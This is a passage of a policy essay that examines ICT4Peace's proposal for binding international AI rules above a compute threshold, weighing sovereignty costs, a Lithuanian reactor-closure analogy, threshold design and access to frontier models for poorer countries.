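Daniel Stauffacher's ICT4Peace proposal of July 2026 tries to address this complaint. It is modeled on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left other banking rules to each country. For AI, a narrow set of binding rules would cover loss of control and misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. States would cooperate voluntarily on matters such as testing methods and incident reports. Each country would still decide everything else, including rules on deployment, content and data.

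The binding rules would apply equally to American, Chinese and European models, but only to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and showed capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. In return, countries without frontier AI would get help adapting open models, shared regional computing centres and publicly funded open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. ICT4Peace warns that most nations will reject binding rules if the leaders seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". It adds that many countries in the Global South think the nuclear powers never properly delivered the peaceful technology promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

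ICT4Peace answers the sovereignty objection by arguing that a country gives up no meaningful freedom to develop when it promises to avoid disasters that would threaten everyone's development. No government wants to lose control of an AI system, so the promise to avoid that outcome is not itself a constraint. The constraint comes from what a country must do to keep the promise. ICT4Peace specifies which models the binding rules would cover but not what their developers would have to do. A required test might delay a developer by a few weeks, whereas a prohibition could close off a whole industry. The banking comparison doesn't account for this difference, because the large banks could keep lending under the new standards. Those standards also had no legal force until each country adopted them.

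Lithuania's experience shows that avoiding a shared danger can greatly constrain one country. When it joined the European Union, Lithuania promised to close the Soviet-designed reactors that supplied most of its electricity. In a 2008 referendum, about nine in ten voters wanted to keep the remaining reactor running longer, but turnout fell just short of the required half. Lithuania shut it at the end of 2009 and had to import much of its power. The closure may well have been right, but it altered Lithuania's development path.

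If the threshold rises with the state of the art, as the wording about capabilities suggests, it will mainly restrict the leading countries and let others catch up. But a follower's model could then be exempt even if it were as dangerous as the one that had brought the leaders under the rules a few years earlier. If the threshold stays at a fixed level of danger, it will cover more countries as training becomes cheaper, and they will face rules that the leaders did not face at the same stage. ICT4Peace proposes that the UN's scientific panel review the threshold regularly, but the choice between equal opportunity and safety is political.

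Guaranteed access would make the second kind of threshold fairer, but it is hard to guarantee reliably for the most capable models. A developer state can cut off access to a model that runs on its companies' computers, as the United States did in June 2026. Open-weight models avoid this problem only because nobody can recall them, even if they prove dangerous. The safest models to share permanently are those below the threshold. They could help schools, farms and clinics a great deal, but a country that relied on them would still need permission from the United States or China to use the best systems.
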